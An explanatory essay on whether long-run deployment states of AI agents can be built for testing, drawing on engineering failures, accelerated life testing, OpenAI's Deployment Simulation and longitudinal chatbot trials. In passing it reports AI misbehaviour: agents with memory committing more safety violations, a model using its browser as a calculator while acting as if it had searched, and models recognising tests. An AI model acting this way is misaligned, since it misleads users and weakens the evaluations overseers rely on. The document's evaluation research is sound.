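# Long-run AI deployment states that only real time and the outside world can produce

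## What accumulates in a long deployment, and what a tester can write in advance

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Some agents finish a job in minutes, but others stay in service for weeks or months, such as a coding assistant attached to one repository, a support agent that follows a customer's case across sessions, or a purchasing agent that deals with the same suppliers all year. By the third month of such a deployment, the agent's files have grown, the people around it have got used to it, prices and rules have changed, and some of the situations it faces result from its own earlier actions. The long-run state is everything inside and outside the system that has accumulated over long operation and affects what happens next.

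Developers want to know how an agent behaves in that state before they release it. They can easily run more model steps, but they can rarely wait for enough wall-clock time (time as the outside world measures it) to pass. So testers build the long-run state by hand, and readers of the results have to judge how well it represents a real deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

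### How an agent carries its past

A language model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Anything it needs from earlier calls must be in its context window, the text it receives with each call, which is limited in size. The surrounding software therefore has to store information and supply it to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted service for long-running agents, describes the usual methods. Compaction replaces the older part of the window with a summary. A memory tool lets the model write notes to files that later sessions can read. A session log, which only grows, keeps every event outside the window. If the software around the model crashes, a fresh copy reads the log and resumes from the last event, and it will do the same with a log that a tester has invented.

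Testers insert a written history, plant memories, or have a second language model play the user. The result is a synthetic state, meaning a long-run state that testers wrote and that did not develop through real use. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test of agent memory over long tenures, uses a corpus of entirely fictional people and conversations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests holding the earlier history and the task fixed, changing one thing, such as a fact or a permission, and tracing the effect on the evidence the agent loads and the work it completes. A real deployment can't offer that comparison because its history happens only once.

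Methods like these can find problems that a short test would miss. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha and Gu (2026) let memory build up across many unrelated office tasks (records, memos, forms, email) and compared agents under eight memory architectures with a baseline that had no memory. The agents with memory consistently committed more safety violations than the baseline, and memory-induced violations became more frequent with longer exposure. They conclude that testing one memory state is not enough. Their results support testing many lengths of history, but do not yet show a need to wait, since an experimenter can build a task history as fast as the model can work through it.

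### The record inside and the condition outside

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state that accumulated before the current prompt or task. Besides memories, this state includes ledgers of open tasks, permissions, credentials and audit records. It also includes external commitments, such as a half-completed purchase. The survey distinguishes these commitments from internal memory records, but someone must still be able to trace them to the records that authorised them.

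That distinction divides the long-run state into an inside record and an outside condition. The inside record is all the data the agent's software stores and can load again: files, summaries, logs, credentials, and counters. Anyone with access can write it. The outside condition is everything else that the deployment has affected or that has changed around it, including people's habits and beliefs, other agents' strategies, public records, and events. Suppose a tester wants to know how an invoicing agent behaves with a client who, after five months, has stopped checking the invoices. The tester can write "client no longer checks invoices" into the memory file in a few seconds, but that doesn't make a client stop checking them.

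Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw a compatible line when they separate the model, the harness (the software that manages its context and actions), the environment, and the user who delegates authority. In their scheme the environment supplies the state, the rules by which it changes, and the consequences. With other people's reactions pulled out as a term of their own, the outside condition moves like this:

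x(t+1) = f( x(t), a(t), r(t), e(t) )

Here x(t) is the outside condition at step t and a(t) is the system's action. The term r(t) stands for the moves of reactive parties, which are people, organisations or agents whose next move depends on what the system has done. The term e(t) stands for exogenous events, which would have happened whatever the system did. For example, the purchasing agent accepts a supplier's opening quote without haggling (a), so the supplier quotes higher next time (r). Meanwhile, a port closes (e). Next month's prices depend on all of these and on this month's prices (x).

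The inside record follows a simpler rule. Write m(t) for the record and o(t) for whatever the system observes of the outside at that moment. Then

a(t) = π( m(t), o(t) )  and  m(t+1) = g( m(t), o(t), a(t) )

where π is the agent's way of choosing an action and g is the software that updates the record.

These lines show that a tester who writes m(t) and supplies o(t) has everything that determines the next action, except the randomness in the model. A written history is therefore enough to test what the agent does next with a given record and message, provided both are realistic. From the following step onwards, the tester also needs f, r and e, or some stand-in for them, and the conclusion is only as good as the stand-in.

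### Elapsed time alone is no obstacle

The transition above does not depend directly on elapsed time. Time matters because stored data or the outside world changes, and if only a stored number has changed, a tester can enter that number directly. Two failures from conventional engineering illustrate this well because both seem at first to be faults that only a long run could reveal.

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which struck an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by GAO, the US Congress's investigative office. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Its computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted that count to predict where a target would appear next. The conversion had only 24 bits of precision, which caused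 a small timing error that grew in proportion to the count. The error shifted the "range gate", the region of airspace where the radar searches for the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target now outside the gate) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
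| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A hundred hours is 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error comes to roughly one ten-millionth of a second per tick. A tester can reproduce this fault without waiting four days by setting the counter to 3,600,000. GAO checked the Army's repair in a similar way, by carrying out the key calculations for longer run times. The stopgap was to turn the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and cleared the error by resetting the clock to zero.

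The Boeing 787 had a similar fault that took longer to appear. In a 2015 directive (Federal Register, 2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode. If an operator had powered up all four main units at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced that requirement with one to install new software.

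The 2015 directive doesn't give the counter's size or unit, but the arithmetic suggests a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter overflows at 2^31, after 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days. A tester with access to it would start it a few minutes short of the limit and watch what happens.

Linux developers did this with the count of clock ticks since start-up kept by the kernel, the core of the operating system. On 32-bit machines, the count used to wrap round to zero after 497 days. Schmielau (2001), in *config option to debug jiffies wraps*, offered a setting that moved the wrap to five minutes after start-up. About fifteen months later, Schmielau (2003), in *make jiffies wrap 5 min after boot*, made the early wrap unconditional in the development version, so that people who wrote faulty drivers would run into their own bugs.

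All of these are age-dependent hazards, failures whose chance per day changes with how long the same system or relationship has been running. In these cases the age is held entirely in the inside record, so a test takes only minutes, but somebody has to suspect the right variable. An ordinary long run can also reveal counters that nobody thought of, and after the war the Patriot's developers ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by extended running.

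### What a written history may lack

If the hours themselves are not the problem, it may be content that nobody yet knows, the live reaction that comes next, or how often the state arises. A test may have all three problems or none.

The Patriot also illustrates the missing content. Its designers built it to intercept aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Scuds flew at about Mach 5, and no one had used the system against them before. According to GAO, the Army learned more with each launch about how Scuds fly, and it modified the software six times during the conflict. Before the war, any engineer with the source code could have set the system's clock to one hundred hours, but much of what the Army came to know about Scuds in flight could only be learned from real Scuds. Similarly, a tester can give an agent a history with files dated next spring, but the laws, frauds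 and product changes in them will be guesses based on what is known today.

The missing reaction is a separate problem that remains even when every line of the history is true. A written history stops at the present, and then somebody has to answer the agent. Replay, which means feeding a system recorded real events in order on a simulated clock, doesn't help either, because the customer in the recording is responding to what someone said at the time. Testers usually have a language model play the user instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. Their feedback was uniformly positive, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction in a calibrated way.

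Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, worked with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on challenging tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, and they exposed different failures than human users did. The two studies therefore do not show a consistent direction of error, which is harder for a tester to handle than a steady bias that could be subtracted. Both results also come from self-contained service tasks, so neither covers a user in the fourth month of a working relationship, who is unlikely to be easier to imitate.

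Frequency is the gap people most easily overlook, because even a perfectly realistic test may not show how often its scenario occurs in real deployments. A deployment's failure rate is the chance of being in each state it can reach multiplied by the chance of failing there, summed over all those states. Synthetic tests estimate the second factor. If an agent fails in three out of ten written histories of a certain kind, its monthly failure rate could still be almost anything until someone knows how often real deployments produce such a history. Measuring that takes exposure, which is the amount of real operation observed, in units such as user-weeks or agent-days.

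The Army had the data to calculate how long a Patriot battery could run before it failed, but it was wrong about how long crews were running them. On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, it received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. The system loses its target at a shift of 50 percent, and since the shift is proportional to time, it would reach that point after about 20 hours. Officials did not make this calculation. GAO reports that they thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a stretch. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The designers had intended the system to move about and operate for only a few hours in one place, but the Army had generally put its batteries in permanent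 positions to guard fixed sites. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials could have calculated the time limit at a desk, but the crews' habits were an outside condition that somebody had to go and observe.

### Four sources that resist construction

The unknown content and missing reactions in the transition come from four sources. The nearest is the agent's users, who over weeks come to trust it, rely on it, stop checking it or tire of it. A memory file can describe this change but can't cause it. The second source is exogenous events, which nobody can write down before they happen. The third is other agents, including customers, rivals and automated systems, which adjust their strategies to the agent they are dealing with, sometimes against its interests. The fourth is the world's response to the system's own earlier actions. When a deployment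 changes the data that the same system later encounters, this is called a performative effect. The purchasing agent's rising quotes are a small example.

A hazard that depends on none of these is probably closer to the 787's counter, and a tester can reproduce it without waiting for it to develop. Testers need a procedure to tell the two kinds apart because a single failure often involves both. For instance, a stale permission in a file may do harm only once the person who used to catch such problems has stopped checking.

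## Sorting long-run hazards by whether they can be compressed

Long-run failures usually need several things to go wrong, and some of those take much longer to reproduce than others. In the stale permission example, testers can see within minutes whether the agent uses the permission, but the person who catches such mistakes may take months to stop looking. It therefore makes sense to judge each part of a failure separately, which also shows where a fix would help. If the agent reliably ignores expired permissions, this failure can't happen, however inattentive the person becomes.

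A hazard is compressible if testers can produce the state in which it arises much faster than a real deployment would, and if the same cause then leads to the same failure. People often forget the second condition.

### Five questions, in order

1. Can someone write the state down? An outdated discount rule is a line in a file, so a tester who writes the line has created the state itself. A tester who writes "this customer has lost patience" has only described one.
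2. Does anyone know its content today? Suppliers have always gone bankrupt, and a tester can write a convincing notice of bankruptcy without knowing which supplier will fail or when. Nobody can write out a fraud that no one has invented yet.
3. Does the cause run at the speed of the model's steps, or at the speed of people and institutions? Notes pile up and summaries lose detail with each step, so running the agent faster brings these problems on sooner. Habits, contract renewals and court rulings take as long as they take.
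4. Does what follows depend on a live reaction? If the failure is complete once the agent has acted, for example by paying a refund it shouldn't, the test can stop there. If the harm comes from what somebody does next, testers need that person or a stand-in they have reason to believe.
5. Did the system's own acts create the state? If so, records from an earlier system may not contain it, because that system acted differently. The agent under test has to produce the history itself, in an environment that responds to it.

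In the notation used earlier, the questions are whether the hazard sits in the record m(t), whether anyone can foresee the events e(t), how fast the outside condition x(t) changes, whether the reactions r(t) matter, and whether x(t) depends on the agent's own past actions. A hazard is fully compressible if testers can write its state using content known today, its cause runs at the speed of the model, and it involves neither a live reaction nor the agent's own past. Many hazards fail one or two of these conditions, and testers can then use the answers to identify which part needs real time and build the rest.

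### How engineers shorten the wait

Manufacturers had this problem long before AI developers did. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose makers may have only eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. The usual solution is accelerated life testing. Engineers run the parts under harsher conditions, such as greater heat, so that they fail sooner, then use the results to estimate how long the parts would last in normal use.

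For heat, the calculation usually rests on the Arrhenius relationship, which describes how the rate of a simple chemical reaction rises with temperature. The acceleration factor, AF, is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

AF = exp[ (Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test) ]

Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction, in electronvolts (eV). Boltzmann's constant k is 0.00008617 eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The chip maker's page Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a temperature of 55°C in use and 125°C in the test oven. The steps are:

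- 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 = 0.000536
- 0.7 / 0.00008617 = 8,123
- 8,123 × 0.000536 = 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78

Six weeks (1,000 hours) in the oven is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years, though Analog Devices treats it as ten years.

The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. With 0.6 eV in place of 0.7, the factor drops to 42 and the same six weeks stand for less than five years. With 0.8 eV it rises to 145, or more than sixteen years. Testing at one temperature can't show which value is right, so engineers need tests at several temperatures or good knowledge of the chemistry.

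They also need a stress that doesn't change the failure mechanism. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, defines true acceleration as producing the same failures as normal use, but much sooner. It adds that each kind of failure has its own acceleration factor, so one factor is unlikely to fit two mechanisms.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that broke this condition. To estimate how long the LEDs would last at 20°C and 20 milliamps, engineers tested them at six temperatures and two currents. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new kind of failure appeared. The engineers' first analysis included those results and gave physically impossible estimates of life under normal conditions, so they had to leave that setting out of the final analysis. If the estimates had been wrong but plausible, the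 error might have gone unnoticed.

A correct calculation can also give a misleading lifetime. Electronics Cooling (2017) gives the example of a memory device with an activation energy of 1.13 eV and a life of 10 years at 85°C. At 45°C the formula gives about 3,800 years, but something else would presumably break long before then. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability engineer Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 "not unreasonable" but thought that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". By that standard, even the factor of 78 needs solid evidence for the activation energy of 0.7 eV it assumes.

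### Which AI hazards meet the condition

Testers can't age an agent with heat, but they can make it work faster, as engineers do with some products. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months if the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. That condition doesn't always hold. A toaster has to cool between uses, or the extra heat changes how it fails. Some copier parts last for more pages when the machine prints faster. Products can also deteriorate while idle, and Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time among the pitfalls of this kind of test.

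If an agent takes 200 steps a day in service and testers can run 200 steps in ten minutes, the acceleration factor is 144, and testers can run a year of steps in two and a half days. This factor is valid for failures that depend on the number of steps or records. Those seem to include the safety violations that Al-Tawaha and Gu traced to growing memory, since the violations appeared as the agents worked through more tasks.

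Idle time is harder to simulate. Between a deployed agent's steps, goods sell, invoices fall due and people reply to messages. Testers can advance a simulated clock and insert such changes, but only the ones they think of.

For people the factor is close to 1. If a tester sent a shop owner a year's worth of approval requests in two and a half days, she might well stop reading them because she was overwhelmed. In a real deployment, she would stop because months of checking had turned up nothing wrong. The test would have created a new failure mechanism, much as the hottest setting did with the LEDs.

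Each hazard has its own compression factor, so a compressed year doesn't age the whole deployment by a year. At the end of the run, the agent has twelve months of notes, but its owner has known it for less than a week and its suppliers have never dealt with it, a combination that never occurs in a real deployment.

Engineers also run tests that push a product until something breaks. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that these tests find weak points but are too short and too extreme to assess reliability. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent heavily on removing a fault that only the extreme stress could cause. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour, can likewise show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

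### Deployment Simulation, the best case for synthetic testing

The best evidence that synthetic tests can be informative about real use comes from Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversation histories instead of invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure. Testers take recent conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, and replace the earlier model's reply with one from the new model. They grade the new replies for unwanted behaviour, and the share of bad replies is their forecast for the new model. After release, they measure the same share in real traffic to check the forecast.

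OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering releases from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and made those for earlier models retrospectively. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% compared with 5.4%), whereas it classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests.

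The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), has more mixed results. It compared the method with assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Overall, the simulation was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a forecast is most useful. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

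Williams and colleagues also found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the live service. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This bears on the fifth question, because the earlier model partly wrote every borrowed conversation, which might make it the wrong starting point for a new model. For chat, and for closely related models, it seems to matter little who wrote the earlier replies. It would be rash to assume the same for an agent that inherits a year of another agent's orders and promises.

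The method has clearer limits on the other questions. It regenerates a single reply, so it doesn't capture how users and a model adapt to each other. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but a few more turns are far from months of use. The borrowed conversations also come from the past, and OpenAI warns that a world event, a new tool or a change of season may make future ones different. The method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Rates also change after release. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one deployment than between one deployment and the next, although changes to the models' instructions during that time make this hard to interpret.

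OpenAI has extended the method to agents, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulates the tools' responses. It has access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. With these resources, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without them, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

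This result is impressive for tools but is weaker evidence about people, because a code repository's response follows from its files, while a supplier's next quote depends on what they expect the agent to accept. Even without people involved, a replay can miss a known failure. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it cautioned that the model would not repeat the behaviour every time, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect.

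### A shop run by an agent for a year

In an invented example, an agent orders the stock, sets the prices and answers customers' messages at a small homeware shop for a year, and the owner approves the larger orders. Companies have put agents in charge of real shops, but an invented one can include every kind of hazard. In the table, "build" means that testers can produce the hazard before release. "Build in part" means that they can test the agent's side of it but need real operation for the rest, and "wait" means that the main uncertainty is how other people will behave. The verdicts come from applying the five questions, not from trials.

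| Hazard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets a promise to a regular customer after summarising its notes many times. | Build | The loss depends on the number of summaries, and testers can run a year of messages in days. |
| It keeps granting a discount that ended in March. | Build | The old rule is a line in a file, and testers can set the date. |
| It orders too much in January because December's sales dominate its notes. | Build | The shop's records contain real sales from past winters. |
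| A supplier goes bankrupt after taking a deposit. | Build | The date is unknown, but the event is familiar and testers can insert it on any date. |
| An item sells out, the agent sees no sales, and it concludes that nobody wants the item. | Build | The agent causes this itself, but an empty shelf always sells nothing, so a simulated shop can reproduce it. |
| The owner stops reading the orders she approves. | Build in part | Testers can see what the agent does when every request gets a yes. How soon the owner reaches that point depends on months of experience. |
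| Someone invents a new fraud, or a new consumer law arrives. | Build in part | Made-up examples can show whether the agent asks for help. The real content doesn't exist yet. |
| A rival's pricing software responds to the agent's prices. | Build in part | Testers can use existing pricing programs, but not the changes the rival will make after seeing the agent at work. |
| Suppliers raise their quotes because the agent rarely haggles. | Wait | The size of the increase depends on what suppliers learn from the agent and how far they push it. |
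| Customers discover a complaint that always gets a refund, and tell others. | Wait | Testers can look for such complaints, but only real customers will show which ones spread and how fast. |

The item that sells out shows why the fourth and fifth questions need to be separate. The agent's own actions create that state, so another shop's history may not contain it, but the failure doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Testers can give a simulated shop a level of demand that the agent can't see, let the agent run the shop for a simulated year, and check whether it stops ordering things people want. If disappointed customers then leave for good, that is a separate hazard and belongs with those that can't be compressed.

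The verdicts also depend on the shop. If every supplier sells at a published list price, haggling hardly matters and the hazard largely disappears.

Companies already build some of this for customer messages. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations. A batch of 100 took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. Nubank replaced every tool that changes stored data with an imitation, so the tests did not examine persistent state or side effects. In the homeware shop, the untested parts would be the stock levels, deposits and open orders.

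### Two ways to get the sorting wrong

The supplier hazard is easy to simulate but can't be compressed that way, because the tester has to choose how the supplier behaves. A tester might program a supplier to raise its quote by 0.5% each time the agent accepts without haggling, then run 52 weekly orders in an hour. Prices would end the year 30% higher. With a 2% increase, they would end 180% higher. Both results come entirely from the number the tester chose, so neither is evidence about real suppliers. Calculating a chip's lifetime from a guessed activation energy has the same problem.

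Such a simulation can still be useful if the tester varies the assumption, as Escobar and Meeker recommend for uncertain inputs in accelerated tests. If the agent loses the shop money under every plausible kind of supplier, the developer has good reason to fix the agent now. If the agent copes with all of them, a real supplier may still behave in a way that nobody thought to include. If the result depends on the assumption, only dealings with real suppliers can settle it.

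The opposite mistake is to wait for a hazard to occur when testers could have simulated it. For example, a team might wait until December to see how the agent handles its first Christmas, even though the shop has records from several earlier ones. Those records show what sold, when deliveries ran late and how sharply demand fell in January. Testers can use them to replay those weeks hundreds of times with different delays and starting stock. The live shop would provide only one Christmas a year and could lose money on any mistakes.

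The replay's one weakness is that last year's customers were responding to last year's prices. The testers can avoid this problem by keeping prices at their old levels and examining only the ordering. Only the customers' response to the agent's own Christmas prices then has to wait for December.

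## Relationships with real users that change over weeks

Users are the easiest of the four sources to study, because researchers can recruit people, give them a chatbot and question them every week. Chatbots are simpler than agents because they only talk, but people still get used to them over weeks, and several research groups have measured this change.

### A month with the same chatbot

Developers tune models on people's reactions to short, separate conversations, but people then use those models for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) began with the concern that this tuning rewards the wrong behaviour if people's later impressions differ from their first ones.

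The researchers varied how relationship-seeking Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was. A relationship-seeking model makes jokes, shows emotion, claims to have had life experiences and signals that it cares about the user. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it wrote. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength. At λ = +1 the model was at its warmest, at 0 it was unchanged, and at −1 they subtracted the pattern, which made the model cold and formal. They also used +0.5 and −0.5.

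A written instruction could have done something similar, but users can get a model to stop following its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style halfway through, models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while models under a strong steering vector shifted by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the trial. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

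After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was on a scale of 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People tiring of the relationship-seeking versions explains only about half of this change, because those versions lost 0.17 points per session while the relationship-avoiding ones gained 0.19. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two and stayed stable all month.

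Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer models. Over the same weeks, participants' score for feeling connected to the model and understood by it fell by 1.70 points a week, again faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues describe this using addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting more of it.

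Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. It may have been a reaction to the approaching end rather than something that grew week by week. The two are hard to tell apart because everyone stopped after the same number of weeks.

People also differed widely around these averages. Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each participant and found that 45.2% came to like and want the model more, while 23.0% came to like it less but want it more. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person falls into the second group. They call this group's pattern a dependency profile, but they sorted people by the direction of each trend, however slight, so the group must include many mild cases.

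### What a one-session test would have concluded

Kirk and colleagues ran both trials, so readers can see which findings a short test would have produced. The table compares relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding versions, and any numbers are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people find the model | 11 points higher | 4 points higher |
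| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | No significant effect a month later (+1.3) | 5.8 points higher |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | No significant effect a month later (+0.9) | 4.9 points higher |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the model | No effect of dose | Depends on dose, with a peak at moderate warmth |
| Emotional and social health | No effect | No effect |

A developer who saw only the short-test results in the middle column would conclude that warmth makes a model much more appealing and has no lasting effect on people. They would overstate the preference for warmth nearly threefold and miss its effects on what people want and believe afterwards. They would be right, however, that it has no lasting effect on emotional and social health.

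The goodbye result is the only one in the table that doesn't rely on self-reports. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye then, so a good deal of this behaviour is probably ordinary politeness.

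The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the trials, so differences between the columns are weaker evidence than differences within them. People in the longer trial also had more conversations, not just more time, and nobody knows whether twenty conversations in one weekend would have produced the same changes. They talked to the model for only 100 to 200 minutes in total over the month, and it isn't clear what the gaps between conversations contributed.

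### Whether the change is in the person or the record

The memory arm of the main trial is relevant to the distinction between the inside record and the outside condition. For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and the researchers added these summaries to the model's instructions. The other half started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the first group gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 and the second gave 33.0.

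Yet memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional or social health. It did make people see the AI slightly more as a friend and less as a tool (by 3.0 points), and made AI seem more conscious (by 4.5 points). The dose of warmth had much larger effects on both, of 14.5 and 11.0 points. Kirk and colleagues describe memory as improving some markers of the relationship but mostly making no difference.

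For everyone in the group without memory, the record m(t) was the same on day 20 as on day 1. Memory made no difference to appeal, so the ratings presumably drifted in that group too. At least for appeal, the change over the month therefore seems to have been in the users rather than the software. If testers wrote four weeks of summaries into the model and asked a new person to rate it, they would probably get first-day ratings.

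*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the two change together. It argues that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so that the same person is using a meaningfully different chatbot at interaction 500 than at interaction 10. The paper is conceptual and has no trial data, but it identifies something Kirk's design left out. Kirk's study used the steering vector to stop users from changing the model's manner. This gave the researchers a controlled dose, but it also blocked one of the main ways a user and a commercial chatbot could shape each other. The memory arm tested only whether remembered facts matter, over 20 short conversations.

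It would also be a mistake to apply the result to agents. Even if remembering a user's birthday doesn't change how much they enjoy a chat, an agent that remembers a password can do things it otherwise couldn't. Al-Tawaha and Gu's agents behaved less safely as their memory grew, with no human relationship involved.

### Where the other trials disagree

The closest comparison is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers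 couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of these changes.

The study's most quoted result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after controlling for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Someone having a bad month might have talked more because of it, so the result doesn't show that more time with the chatbot makes people lonelier.

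The two large trials appear to conflict on the effect of personal conversations, but they used different comparison groups and measures. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with debating UK policy, and the gap grew from week 1 to week 4. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report less emotional dependence among people given personal topics than among people who could discuss anything they liked, including their feelings. Reliance in Kirk's trial included acting on the AI's advice, whereas Fang's scale measured distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot. It is probably best to treat the effect of topic as unsettled.

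The disagreement with *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) is more instructive. For five weeks in 2024, 89 people used one of four commercial chatbots for emotional and social conversations, and 60 others carried on as usual. The chatbots seemed more empathetic to the chatbot users as the study went on, while Kirk's participants felt less and less understood. The timing of the first measurement could explain much of this difference. Chandra and colleagues took theirs before the assigned conversations began, when many participants expected little or no emotional intelligence from the chatbots, so their results include the pleasant surprise of the first days. Kirk's participants first answered the question after a week of use, when that surprise had passed.

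A related problem is that Fang and colleagues took their baseline for emotional dependence after one week of use, so it includes any dependence that formed during that week. Some things do settle that early. Kirk's participants had formed a view of the AI as a tool or a friend by the end of week 1 and hardly changed it afterward.

Chandra and colleagues also found that attachment can grow without a matching change in dependence. Attachment rose by 33 percentage points more in the active group than in the other, although the confidence interval runs from 2 to 64. Dependence did not differ between the groups. One participant wrote that they cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT and expected to miss it deeply. A scale of problematic use may not identify someone like that.

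The clearest null result comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). It randomly assigned 183 people to 21 days of either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games, and analysed the 155 who finished. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. On days 7 and 14, Replika users wished for company and support more than the word-game players did. This difference would have counted as a finding in a two-week trial, but it was no longer significant by day 21.

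### How supervision changes with experience

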